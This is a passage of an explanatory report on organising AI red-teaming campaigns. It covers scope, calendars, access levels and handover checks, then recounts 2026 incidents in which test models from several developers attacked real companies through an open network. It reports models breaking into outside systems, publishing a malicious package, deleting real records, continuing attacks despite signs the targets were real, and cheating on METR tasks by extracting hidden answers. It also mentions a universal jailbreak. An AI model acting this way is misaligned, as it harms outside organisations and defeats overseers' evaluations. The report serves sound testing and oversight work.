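| Telling others affected | Decides who informs them, and keeps the red team up to date if it does so itself | Informs them if that is its job, and otherwise considers asking what has happened |

Other companies may need to hear about a flaw because their models can have it too. Sinha and colleagues cite a flaw that let researchers extract training data. The researchers reported it to OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

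The opposing view is that AI is fundamentally different from other software, so cybersecurity's structure fits it badly. Its supporters want separate centres to handle reports of AI flaws and separate bounty programmes with their own rules. They worry that imposing the wrong structure while the technology is changing fast would hold the field back.

Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness lies in the AI or in the software around it. They add that components that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, so somebody has to test the whole system.

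The reply works well for refund fraud, because a fraudster will talk the assistant into a payment or break into the payment system, whichever is easier. It doesn't work for the question about dialect, where no attacker is looking for a route. Sinha and colleagues accept that AI creates social and psychological harms beyond the usual concerns of cybersecurity, and advise teams to consult psychologists or sociologists. They also accept that many AI flaws have no known fix, whereas a small code change often repairs an ordinary security flaw. Another difference, according to OWASP, is that testers can find it hard to tell a successful attack from normal variation in a model's answers.

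The agreement between host and red team transfers well from cybersecurity to AI because it covers people's duties to each other, which are much the same whatever the testers attack. Cybersecurity's ideas of what counts as a flaw and when it has been fixed transfer less well. The specimen page therefore has ordinary stop conditions but specifies ten repeats of each attack.

### Narrow and open-ended scope

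The company could tell the contractor to look for false claims in Portuguese about missing parcels, or to make the assistant misbehave in any way they can. With the narrow instruction, the testers will examine one trick thoroughly but probably miss the instalment fraud. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes most red teaming as aiming to cover every kind of harm a system might do, and the open instruction suits that aim. OpenAI uses both kinds of instruction. According to Ahmad and colleagues, it often gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks, but may set the areas and threat models in advance for more structured campaigns.

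Open instructions don't always produce a broad search. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, broad goals were more common than specific ones, partly because developers hoped for variety. But some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. The instructions may not have been the main cause, since crowdworkers and event visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while red teaming in two other cases lasted six or seven months. None of the six exercises gave a crowd both open instructions and plenty of time, so we can't tell from them whether instructions or time matters more.

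Feffer and colleagues (2026) tested instructions directly, though on AI attackers instead of people. They took five real sets of instructions written for human testers and rewrote each for three kinds of harm and three levels of detail. The broadest versions named only a general category such as physical harm, the intermediate ones narrowed this to, for example, loss of life, and the most specific asked about one particular poison. An AI model used the 45 versions to write 22,500 attacks on five models, including itself, and revised attacks that failed. A second AI model judged the answers.

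The attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with broad instructions, 16.1% with intermediate ones and 17.3% with the most specific. For physical harm, the success rate fell steadily from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more specific. One likely reason is that a well-defended model refuses when it detects the name of a poison but answers a vaguer request. For psychological harm, the rate dropped from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%.

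These differences are small, and success rates can't settle the dispute about scope because they measure how often attacks work, not how many different flaws they reveal. A team that repeats one effective attack 100 times will have a high success rate but only one finding. The study also found that attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%, against 18.7% without a definition), perhaps because a formal definition made refusals more likely. Human testers won't refuse to work because a contract defines fraud, so the refund company has no reason to delete its definitions.

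Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a result without knowing what instructions the testers had. If the contractor reports only two privacy flaws, this may mean that the assistant protects privacy well, or that the testers followed instructions to spend their time on refunds. The company should keep the signed page of instructions with the results.

Treating harms and systems separately also resolves much of the dispute. An open list of harms takes only testers' time and may turn up something like the instalment fraud, whereas an open list of systems could lead a tester into a stranger's bank details. The specimen page therefore restricts testing to listed systems but reserves a fifth of the contractor's days for unlisted harms. That share is a judgment, and a company with an unfamiliar product should probably reserve more.

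### When the scope doesn't fit

Suppose a tester is arguing with the assistant in Portuguese and it sends her a link that opens what looks like a page of payment records. The payment system is out of scope, so the stop conditions require her to close the page, note the link and the time, and phone the campaign lead. OWASP recommends handling unexpected findings through the organisation's normal escalation procedure.

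But her finding is weak, because she stopped looking before she could tell whether the records were real or how many there were. A triage team that wants full evidence might reject her report. *AI Security Priorities* recommends agreeing in advance on how to handle weaknesses that testers notice but don't manage to exploit. Here the company should accept the report as unconfirmed and have its own security staff investigate the same day. It should also pay for her time, since a contractor paid only for confirmed findings within the scope would have a financial reason not to report the link.

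The test should stop before anyone reads the customer records, even though a real thief would read them. The customers never agreed to take part, and tests at OpenAI's outside partners have shown how easily a model can act beyond its intended boundaries. The company can extend the scope in writing the next morning. The promise not to take legal action also matters, because a tester who fears a lawsuit may not phone at all. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect security researchers who act in good faith.

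A flaw between two components is harder to notice. Suppose the company had given the contractor only the chat and its own employees only the refund tool. When a customer complains in Portuguese, the chat writes a short English note for the tool. One customer writes that the courier has confirmed the loss of her parcel, and the note reads "courier confirmed loss". The contractor checks the note and finds it accurate. The employees check the tool and find that it correctly pays out when a courier confirms a loss. Neither team notices that the tool would pay this refund on the customer's word alone, because the note doesn't say that the claim came from her.

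Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI red teaming for focusing on individual models and overlooking problems that arise between models, users and their surroundings. OWASP cites attacks on Microsoft's Copilot published at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, which mostly exploited weak search permissions rather than flaws in the model. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team describes its work as imitating real attacks on complete systems.

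The specimen page reduces the danger by letting the contractor reach the refund tool through the chat, so the contractor's testers would at least see the wrong payment. The company still needs someone to fix the fault, and the chat's engineers and the tool's engineers can each truthfully say that their part works. The company could avoid this by listing the connections as well as the components and naming one owner for each. Five components (chat, filters, order database, scoring formula and refund tool) have at most ten connections between them, and fewer in practice because some pairs never exchange information.

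In the most awkward case, the client asks for the change. Twelve days into the campaign, the contractor has reported nine ways to get unearned refunds in Portuguese, and the product manager, whose launch date is close, asks to remove Portuguese from scope starting the next day.

She may have a good reason for the change. If the company has decided to launch in English only, more testing in Portuguese would waste the contractor's remaining days. The company can check by asking whether customers will still be able to use whatever was dropped from testing. If the assistant will still answer in Portuguese after launch, the change serves only to protect the launch date.

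The division of duties that Sinha and colleagues propose helps little here, because the host defines the scope and the red team puts the host's goals first. The contractor may advise against the change but has no right to refuse it. *AI Security Priorities* suggests rewarding red teams for thorough discovery instead of minimal effort, but that doesn't help when the client wants less discovery and also decides on the next contract.

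A written record gives the contractor some protection. The specimen page requires the product manager to record the change with her name, her reason and the date, which may be enough to make her reconsider. Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that reports should point out any significant risk testers knowingly left unexamined. The contractor's report should therefore state that testing in Portuguese stopped on day 12, after nine findings, at the company's request. Before signing the scope, the contractor should insist on the right to include such a statement, because by day 12 it will have very little bargaining power.

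## When each team tests

The contractor's signed page lists Snapshot 14 but gives no handover date. If the company hands the snapshot over early, it has weeks to make repairs, but some findings will apply to a version that no customer ever uses. If it waits until the product is nearly final, the findings will apply to the real product, but there will be no time to act on them. No single date avoids both problems, so companies usually need to test more than once and decide which team tests which version.

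### Four kinds of access

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of model access, which differ mainly in their safeguards. The table summarises what they think testers can learn from each kind. The last column is a suggestion for the refund assistant.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they will miss | Suitable testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | The underlying risk, early enough to influence the first rounds of safety training | How the finished product behaves. The model is hard to use at this stage and may not show everything it will later be able to do | Employees |
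| Before release, some safeguards | Whether trained refusals work, and what further training has added to the model's abilities | The effect of filters that the company hasn't built yet | Employees, with a Portuguese speaker from the contractor for a day or two |
| Before release, safeguards in both model and system | Whether refusals and filters work together | How well the company detects and bans abusers, if that part isn't running yet | The contractor |
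| After release | How the whole product behaves, including monitoring and bans | Flaws that hurt the first customers before anyone tested | Bounty hunters and the public |

Providing a version without safeguards also takes more work than it seems to, because a developer may have to build and run a non-standard model just for the testers.

An early finding is useful if it can change the design. Suppose employees show the bare assistant 50 forged letters from couriers and it accepts 30 as real. The company may decide that a letter alone should never be enough for a refund, and that rule will still protect it ten snapshots later. If the employees instead find that one odd phrase causes the model to make errors, the next round of training will probably make the finding obsolete.

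OpenAI's list combines how finished the model is with how many safeguards surround it, but a company can separate the two. For example, testers can attack a finished model with its safeguards off. METR received GPT-5.6 Sol both as the final checkpoint (a saved version of a model from a particular point in training) and in the "railfree" version.

With both versions, testers can measure how much the safeguards matter. If the finished refund assistant pays 2 of 100 false claims with its filters on and 40 with them off, the company depends heavily on the filters and should be careful about loosening them. An early test of the bare model can't provide this comparison, because the model will have changed by the time the filters exist.

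### A calendar worked backwards from release

The refund assistant is scheduled for release on day 60. The company's campaign lead counts back from that date and gives each task the minimum time needed to do it properly.

| Task | Working days | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Managers decide whether to release | 3 | Days 58–60 |
| The contractor retests the repaired assistant | 5 | Days 53–57 |
| The blue team makes its fixes | 10 | Days 43–52 |
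| The contractor reports, and the company triages the findings (sorts them by validity, duplication, severity and owner) | 5 | Days 38–42 |
| The contractor attacks the assistant | 15 | Days 23–37 |
| Onboarding: the testers learn how orders and refunds work | 5 | Days 18–22 |

These tasks take 43 days, so the company must freeze Snapshot 14 by the end of day 17. Its internal red team can attack earlier versions until then, while the lawyers finish the contract and an engineer sets up the 20 fictional customer accounts.

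Only the contractor's copy is frozen. The blue team can keep changing another copy, but the contractor will have just five days to check those changes. The fixes alone will produce a new snapshot, so customers will get a version that the contractor has tested for five days, not 15. The calendar also has no room for a failed retest. If a repair doesn't work, the managers have three days to delay the release or accept the flaw.

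Now suppose the filters are late and the company freezes the snapshot on day 27, ten days behind schedule. It has already announced the release date and won't move it, so the attack still has to end on day 37 for triage and fixes to start on time. Onboarding takes up days 28–32, which leaves days 33–37 for the external test, five days instead of 15.

The contractor's four testers now have 20 person-days for attacks instead of 60. The signed page reserves 16 person-days for harms that nobody listed. If the contractor keeps that reserve, four person-days remain for refund fraud, privacy, dialect and abusive replies.

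In the shorter test, the team mostly misses flaws that are hard to find. If it has a 10% chance of finding a flaw each day, its chance of finding that flaw is 79% over 15 days (1 − 0.9^15) but 41% over five (1 − 0.9^5). For an obvious flaw, with a 50% chance each day, the chance over five days is still 97%. The contractor's report will therefore contain most of the obvious flaws and may look quite respectable. One reason managers find the test so easy to shorten is that the missed flaws are much less visible than an unfinished repair.

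The company has other options:

- It can onboard the testers on Snapshot 13, before the freeze. This recovers five days.
- The contractor can report each flaw on the day it finds it, so that final reporting and triage take two days instead of five. The blue team must then make repairs on its own copy, or the contractor's target will change during the test.
- The company can drop the retest and the decision period. This recovers eight days, but the managers would release the assistant without knowing whether the repairs worked.
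- It can move the release by ten days and keep the whole test.

Early onboarding and daily reports together recover eight of the ten lost days and give the contractor 13 days for its attack. They cost little, but the company has to arrange them before it knows whether the filters will be late. Agreeing on a minimum test length when signing the scope would also help. For example, the company could agree to postpone the release if the external test falls below ten days.

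If the company can't move the date, it can release the assistant to fewer people. On day 60 it might admit 500 customers and cap refunds at £20 while the contractor finishes. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 in stages, but at the US government's request, according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). It began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners and planned a general release in the following weeks.

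For some models, testing should be scheduled back from the first internal use rather than from release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. Such a model could do damage as soon as employees run it with tools. OpenAI therefore introduced alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model keeps to its developer's intentions) that can block internal use. A period of restricted use followed before more staff could use the model as a coding agent. The equivalent date for the refund assistant is the first day it can move real money, even in a trial with staff accounts.

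### How long outside testers have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had drastically cut the time it spent on safety testing. Citing eight people familiar with the matter, the newspaper said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days for their evaluations, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the newer o3 had days. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* adds that some of GPT-4's dangers came to light only two months into testing, so a test of a few days would presumably have missed them.

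The Financial Times also reported that testers examined checkpoints that OpenAI then developed further. A former technical employee called this bad practice. The newspaper also criticised OpenAI for running some specialised misuse tests, which involve fine-tuning (extra training on a chosen subject), only on older, less capable models.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard requires fine-tuning tests and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

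The reply about efficiency is plausible for tests that already exist, since a computer can run thousands of scripted attacks overnight. It is less convincing for human testers, who still need time to learn a new model and think of new attacks. Outsiders would also have to test both checkpoints to confirm that they are almost identical. But the contrast between six months and a few days may exaggerate the change, because the six months seem to cover all the testing of GPT-4, while the few days are how long particular testers had for o3.

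METR said it evaluated OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini "in a relatively short time" with only simple agent software, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The table lists these cases with METR's other tests of OpenAI models.

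| Model | Outside tester | Version | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | An earlier checkpoint | Access one week before release | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | For o3, outside assessors in general received early versions and launch candidates | "A relatively short time" | TechCrunch |
| GPT-5 | METR | A version available before release | Access four weeks before release | METR |
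| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Safeguards as they stood before OpenAI's last repairs | Six hours of expert red teaming produced a serious finding | Transformer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | METR's account gives no length | METR |

METR had four weeks before the release of GPT-5, four times as long as before that of GPT-4.5, so its testing time has not simply shrunk. But even four weeks, or 20 working days, would be too late a start for the refund company, which needs 23 working days for triage, fixes, retest and decision. An outside tester who started four weeks before the refund assistant's release would be starting after the contractor should have finished.

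This matters less for METR than for the contractor. METR mainly measures what a model can do, and a developer can act on that result without repairing anything, by deciding whether to release the model. A late finding about broken safeguards is harder to act on, as in the GPT-5.5 case.

AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for cyberattacks. But AISI, the obvious team to check the repair because it had found the flaw, couldn't properly test the final configuration. Transformer concluded that nobody knew whether the safeguards were good enough, which is a little too strong because OpenAI's other outside testers had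 checked them.

Six hours were enough here only because the testers found something. Six hours without a finding would have proved very little.

Evaluators need time to interpret their results as well as to attack the model. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. METR got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When it discarded the cheating attempts, it got 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If nobody had had time to read what the model did, METR could have run the same tasks just as quickly and published a single misleading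 number.

Large releases involve several outside testers, whose results can be compared only if they all test the same snapshot. AISI and Apollo Research were among those who tested GPT-6 Astra, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, and OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks. Developers now release new frontier models every few months, The Indian Express reports, while one testing firm, Irregular, runs tests that last days or weeks. Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* also reported late testing, so the problem isn't confined to the largest developers.

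### The European provision on testing time

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers who sign it promise to give evaluation teams enough time, and it gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most of its main risks and evaluation methods. The four main risks are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and mass manipulation.

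The figure is an example, not a strict minimum, so a developer could argue that a particular test needs less. It also covers designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analyzing the results, so a team that gets exactly 20 days may spend only half of them testing the model. The same standard applies to internal teams and independent outside evaluators.

The refund assistant is far too modest a product for the code to cover, but its schedule is still a useful comparison. Under the original plan, the contractor has 20 working days for onboarding and attack, plus time for its report. After the delay, it has ten, plus up to five for the report, which would fall short of the European figure even if all 15 counted. METR's four weeks with GPT-5 would just meet that figure if METR could use every working day, but its one week with GPT-4.5 would not.

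Signatories to the code must use independent outside evaluators as well as their own, unless their model is similar to, and no riskier than, one already judged safe, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. If the refund company opened a call like that on day 1, the call would close on day 20, three days after the freeze. A developer that wants outside testers therefore has to start looking before it knows exactly what they will test.

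CSET explains that the code is voluntary and is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers, including Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud, using the code's provisions on outside evaluators as a reference point.

As the refund calendar shows, the provision gives evaluators time to test but doesn't by itself set aside time for repairs. A developer could give outsiders 20 full business days ending the evening before release. The code forbids developers to go ahead if they judge the risks unacceptable, so a sufficiently alarming result should stop the release. If the result were less alarming, the developer would decide whether to delay the release for repairs.

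### What should trigger a new test

After release, the company should test again whenever a change might make an earlier result untrue.

| What changes | Example | Earlier results in doubt | Least new testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that training adjusts | The company retrains its language model | Nearly all of them | All automated tests, then human attacks on refunds in both languages |
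| Tools | The assistant can now issue gift vouchers | Any judgment of how much a successful lie can cost | A human campaign on the voucher tool and its connections |
| System prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation | A new line tells it to be generous to loyal customers | Every result about turning down a claim | All automated tests the same day, and a few hours of attack by an employee |
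| Filters | The company loosens a filter after honest customers complain | Flaws that the company considered fixed because the filter caught them | All old attacks, with the filter on and off |
| User group | The company opens the assistant to shoppers in Spain | Results may still hold, but none of them covers the new customers | Human testers who speak Spanish and know how people shop there |

A new user group is the easiest change to overlook, because the software may stay the same. But an answer that is acceptable for an adult can be a flaw when the user is 14. OpenAI runs separate tests of Astra for users under 18, with stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders and romantic roleplay.

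New tools can also turn a familiar model into a different product. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and added an appendix on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A team testing Astra in a chat window would learn little about what such an agent might do overnight.

The European code has a similar list. Developers must update their risk report when further training, new tools or more computing power during use materially changes what a model can do. They must also update it after serious incidents or near misses, and when better testing methods cast doubt on old results. A developer that deliberately changes a model in one of these ways must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also provide an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's abilities and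 behaviour haven't changed.

Better testing methods and near misses are useful additions to the refund company's list, because they can cast doubt on an old result even when the product hasn't changed. If another shop publishes a trick that fooled its assistant, the refund company should try the trick on its own assistant that day.

Small changes are the hardest to handle. The company may edit its system prompt ten times a month and can't hire a contractor each time. But if employees compare each version only with the previous one, they may approve 30 harmless-looking edits that together produce an assistant nobody has red-teamed. They should compare each version with the last one that human testers examined, and run a new campaign when the differences are large or six months have passed.

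This comparison requires the model's version as well as its product name. The Astra card warns that its scores for older OpenAI models may come from later versions than those originally launched. Two teams that test a model under the same name a few months apart can therefore get different results because the developer changed it in between.

### What automated tests cover between campaigns

Human campaigns happen a few times a year at most, but a computer can repeat their attacks every night. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company checks the quality of a campaign's data and then turns it into automated tests for later updates. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 to expand a set of prompts written by red teamers for the image generator DALL-E 3. A GPT-4 classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) then checked whether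 the language model that wrote the requests sent to DALL-E refused each forbidden prompt or rewrote it well enough.

The refund company could do the same with the contractor's nine Portuguese frauds. A model writes ten variants of each, and the assistant is tested on every variant ten times a night, which makes 900 conversations. If the assistant pays out in three of them on Monday and 60 on Tuesday, someone should check what changed between the two runs.

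Ten tries may still be too few. If a variant works one time in 20, ten tries will miss it about 60% of the time. The company would need about 60 tries to reduce that chance to 5%.

OpenAI used both people and automation to test GPT-5.6 before its general release, in what it called its most extensive evaluation period yet. For Astra, it replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds with automated attackers. Some of these attackers converse with the model and change their approach based on its answers, which is much closer to what a patient fraudster does than running 900 fixed scripts. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts.

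Automated attackers are still not very inventive. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that they often repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that don't work. Its researchers tried to improve them by rewarding an attacking model both for succeeding and for differing from its earlier attempts. The attacks became more varied and still worked, but a person first had to choose the goal, such as getting ChatGPT to give illicit advice. A program set up to generate lies about missing parcels could produce thousands of them and still miss the instalment fraud, which depends on knowing that Brazilian shoppers pay in instalments.

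Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI dropped two sets of tests for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) because recent models passed almost all of them. On another set, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. A score that high may mean that the model is very well protected or that attackers need new ideas, and the company can't tell which from the score alone.

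Comparisons between versions can mislead too. OpenAI's earlier models refuse less often than Astra on a fixed set of attacks in the Astra card. OpenAI says this is expected because it designed the prompts to break earlier models. Part of Astra's lead therefore comes from the choice of prompts. Similarly, when the refund company tests a repaired assistant on the nine frauds that fooled the old one, the repaired version will almost certainly do better, even if it is just as easy to fool in some other way.

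Someone also has to check that the tests work. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the evaluation wrongly. A similar fault in a nightly test could hide failures in the refund assistant for weeks.

Keeping some attacks secret from the people who train the model makes the test results more trustworthy. For its fixed set of attacks on Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to produce training data. The refund company could give the blue team six of the nine Portuguese frauds and withhold the other three. If the repaired assistant resists the six but still pays out on the other three, the blue team has taught it to recognise particular stories without fixing the underlying weakness.

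## Handing the model and the test environment to an outside team

On day 18 of the original calendar, the contractor starts work on Snapshot 14. The company keeps the model and its secret scoring formula on its own servers and gives the contractor a connection to them. The contractor runs the test environment, meaning the computers, networks and accounts used for the test. Here, that is a copy of the shop with invented orders, the 20 invented customers and a dummy payment service that should move no money.

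The company can switch off the model, and the contractor can shut down its own network. But the company can't see that network, and the contractor can't see whether the company has changed a filter. They therefore need a list of what is handed over, with a person responsible for each item and a way to check it.

| Item | What passes over | Who answers for it | Check on the morning of day 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
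| Snapshot identity | The number of the version under test | The company's release engineer | The contractor queries the version number and gets 14 |
| State of the safeguards | A list of refusals and filters, each marked on or off | The head of the blue team | One forbidden request for each filter gives the expected result |
| Credentials | Keys to the model and the 20 customer accounts | The contractor's lead, once the company has issued them | Each key opens the test shop and nothing else |
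| Documentation | How orders and refunds work, and what the dummy payment service imitates | The company's campaign lead | A tester completes an honest refund from the instructions alone |
| Logs | Records of conversations and network traffic | The contractor's engineer | Both sides find the same trial message in their logs |
| Network isolation | A test shop with no route to real systems | The contractor's engineer, with a company engineer watching | Attempts to reach an outside website and the real payment provider fail |
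| Live monitoring | The job of watching for traffic that leaves the test shop | The contractor's engineer by day, the company's duty engineer by night | A deliberate forbidden connection sets off the alarm |
| Power to stop | The means to shut the shop or cut off the model | One named person on each side | Each of them does it once |

The checks might take a morning. Without them, each side can assume in good faith that the other has done a task that neither has done. Suppose the engineers only fill in a form with the line "Environment isolated: yes". The company's engineer ticks it because the contractor hosts the shop, and security contractors normally close their networks. The contractor's engineer opened the network one afternoon to install software and forgot to close it. She ticks the line too, because the company looked at her set-up plan and didn't object. The network is still open,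 so the dummy payment service can reach the real payment provider.

Each engineer relied on the other to test the connection, so neither did. If both had tested it, each with an independent 10% chance of missing the gap, there would have been a 1% chance that both missed it. A better form would have fields for who tried to reach an outside address, when, and what happened.

### The Irregular incidents

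In 2026, models from four developers attacked real organisations because a test network was open. All four worked with Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests unreleased models for hacking ability. Its tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers often lower a model's safeguards for such tests, so a closed network becomes the main protection for people and organisations outside the test.

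On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own test records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have gained internet access. By 24 July the company had found three incidents across six runs, all involving Irregular's environments. The instructions in each run stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online.

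- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
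- An internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company. It stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real.

The search had missed some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, which brings the total to seven runs. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic came across the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other case as severe. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the real company's records, a deletion it hadn't mentioned in July.

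According to OpenAI, one of its models also attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional target, then operated the site with credentials it had found. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems. The model guessed a password at the company with the same name as the fictional target, and used credentials from public repositories at the other two. Meta told reporters only that its models had breached another organisation in a similar way.

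| Developer | When its models reached outsiders | How it learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January for the incident it found last. The earliest of the other three date from April | Its own searches, in July and August | 30 July and 9 September |
| OpenAI | Not public | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not public | Irregular told it | By 7 August |
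| Google | May | Irregular told it at the end of July | 18 September |

Once somebody had looked, the companies passed on warnings fairly quickly. On 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, Anthropic told Irregular and tried to reach the three organisations. Irregular told OpenAI two days later. The two organisations Anthropic reached at first hadn't noticed anything. By September, Anthropic had notified all the affected parties.

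Most of the delay came before anyone started investigating. The April attacks went unnoticed for about three months and the January attack for about seven. PyPI is the only outside party known to have reacted at the time. Its security systems automatically removed the malicious package.

Occasional checks would probably not have helped. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact, and the six runs it found in July were among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six (1 − 0.99^6).

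### Where the accounts differ

Irregular's August 2026 post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, traces every disclosure up to then to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, in which a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a company name and checked whether anyone used it, but they missed a little-known real domain that did. Because the environment had internet access, a few models attacked the real site. Irregular says this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run.

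This explanation fits OpenAI's case, the attacks by Opus 4.7 and one of Gemini's three break-ins, but it fits the rest less well. Anthropic wrote that each of the incidents it reported in July had a different scenario, and the malicious package had nothing to do with a shared company name. All the incidents depended on an internet connection that should have been closed, so Irregular can reasonably call this one underlying issue, but Anthropic's evidence indicates that it affected more than one scenario.

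In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a fuller explanation to an audience in London. According to Bloomberg, he said that human error and a misunderstanding had left the isolation controls wrongly configured, and he also blamed time pressure. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models, according to the post-mortem. Lahav said the company had made the fix on the same day, presumably the day of the discovery, since the known attacks run from January to at least May. He called the fix "very straightforward"; if it was, checking for the fault would also have been easy.

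Anthropic also blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, but neither company has published what each side believed. Irregular may have thought that Anthropic wanted the connection open, or both may have wanted it closed, with each assuming that the other had checked. Either way, both companies acted on an assumption that neither had tested.

The developers' accounts differ most on how far the models themselves were at fault. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the original runs and altered the evidence in front of them:

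- Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- The research model, which had stopped of its own accord in the original run, kept attacking in most of the repeats. Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky.

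Irregular, by contrast, doesn't think its incident shows anything notable about any particular model, because most leading models could have exploited such a poorly protected site. That argument is fair about the models' ability but weak about their behaviour, since in Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's revised view also deserves some extra weight because it is less flattering to Anthropic than its first. But the company still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been closed.

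Outside critics mostly blame the people who ran the tests. In TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’*, Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable argues that the word "rogue" draws attention away from poor engineering and oversight. According to Globes, experts quoted by CNBC found the coverage too dramatic, since the models had orders to look for weaknesses, but thought that monitoring could have stopped the runs in time. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, is less confident that anybody knows how to do this. In a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, she compared the testers to Marie Curie handling radium with her bare hands. Her comparison suits the capabilities of future models better than these incidents, in which an ordinary network check would have found the fault.

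Irregular's openness is also in dispute. The Record reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that in early August the company wouldn't say whether the problem had affected any other clients. By then, Irregular had already told Google about it. Irregular claims in its post-mortem that it waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google commented only a month later, after The Wall Street Journal had revealed the break-ins. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, but it could have said that another client was involved without naming Google.

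Google made sure the companies were informed but saw no need for a public announcement, because Gemini had stopped in all three cases without damaging them. That reason applies only to the victims, and publishing a harmless incident can also prompt another developer to find a harmful one. Anthropic started its search because OpenAI had disclosed an accident, and the search led to the warnings that reached OpenAI, Meta and Google. Late disclosure is common. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger of 59 incidents with AI agents, compiled by the company Manifold Security. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, compared with at least 110 for Google.

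### The same failure without an outside tester

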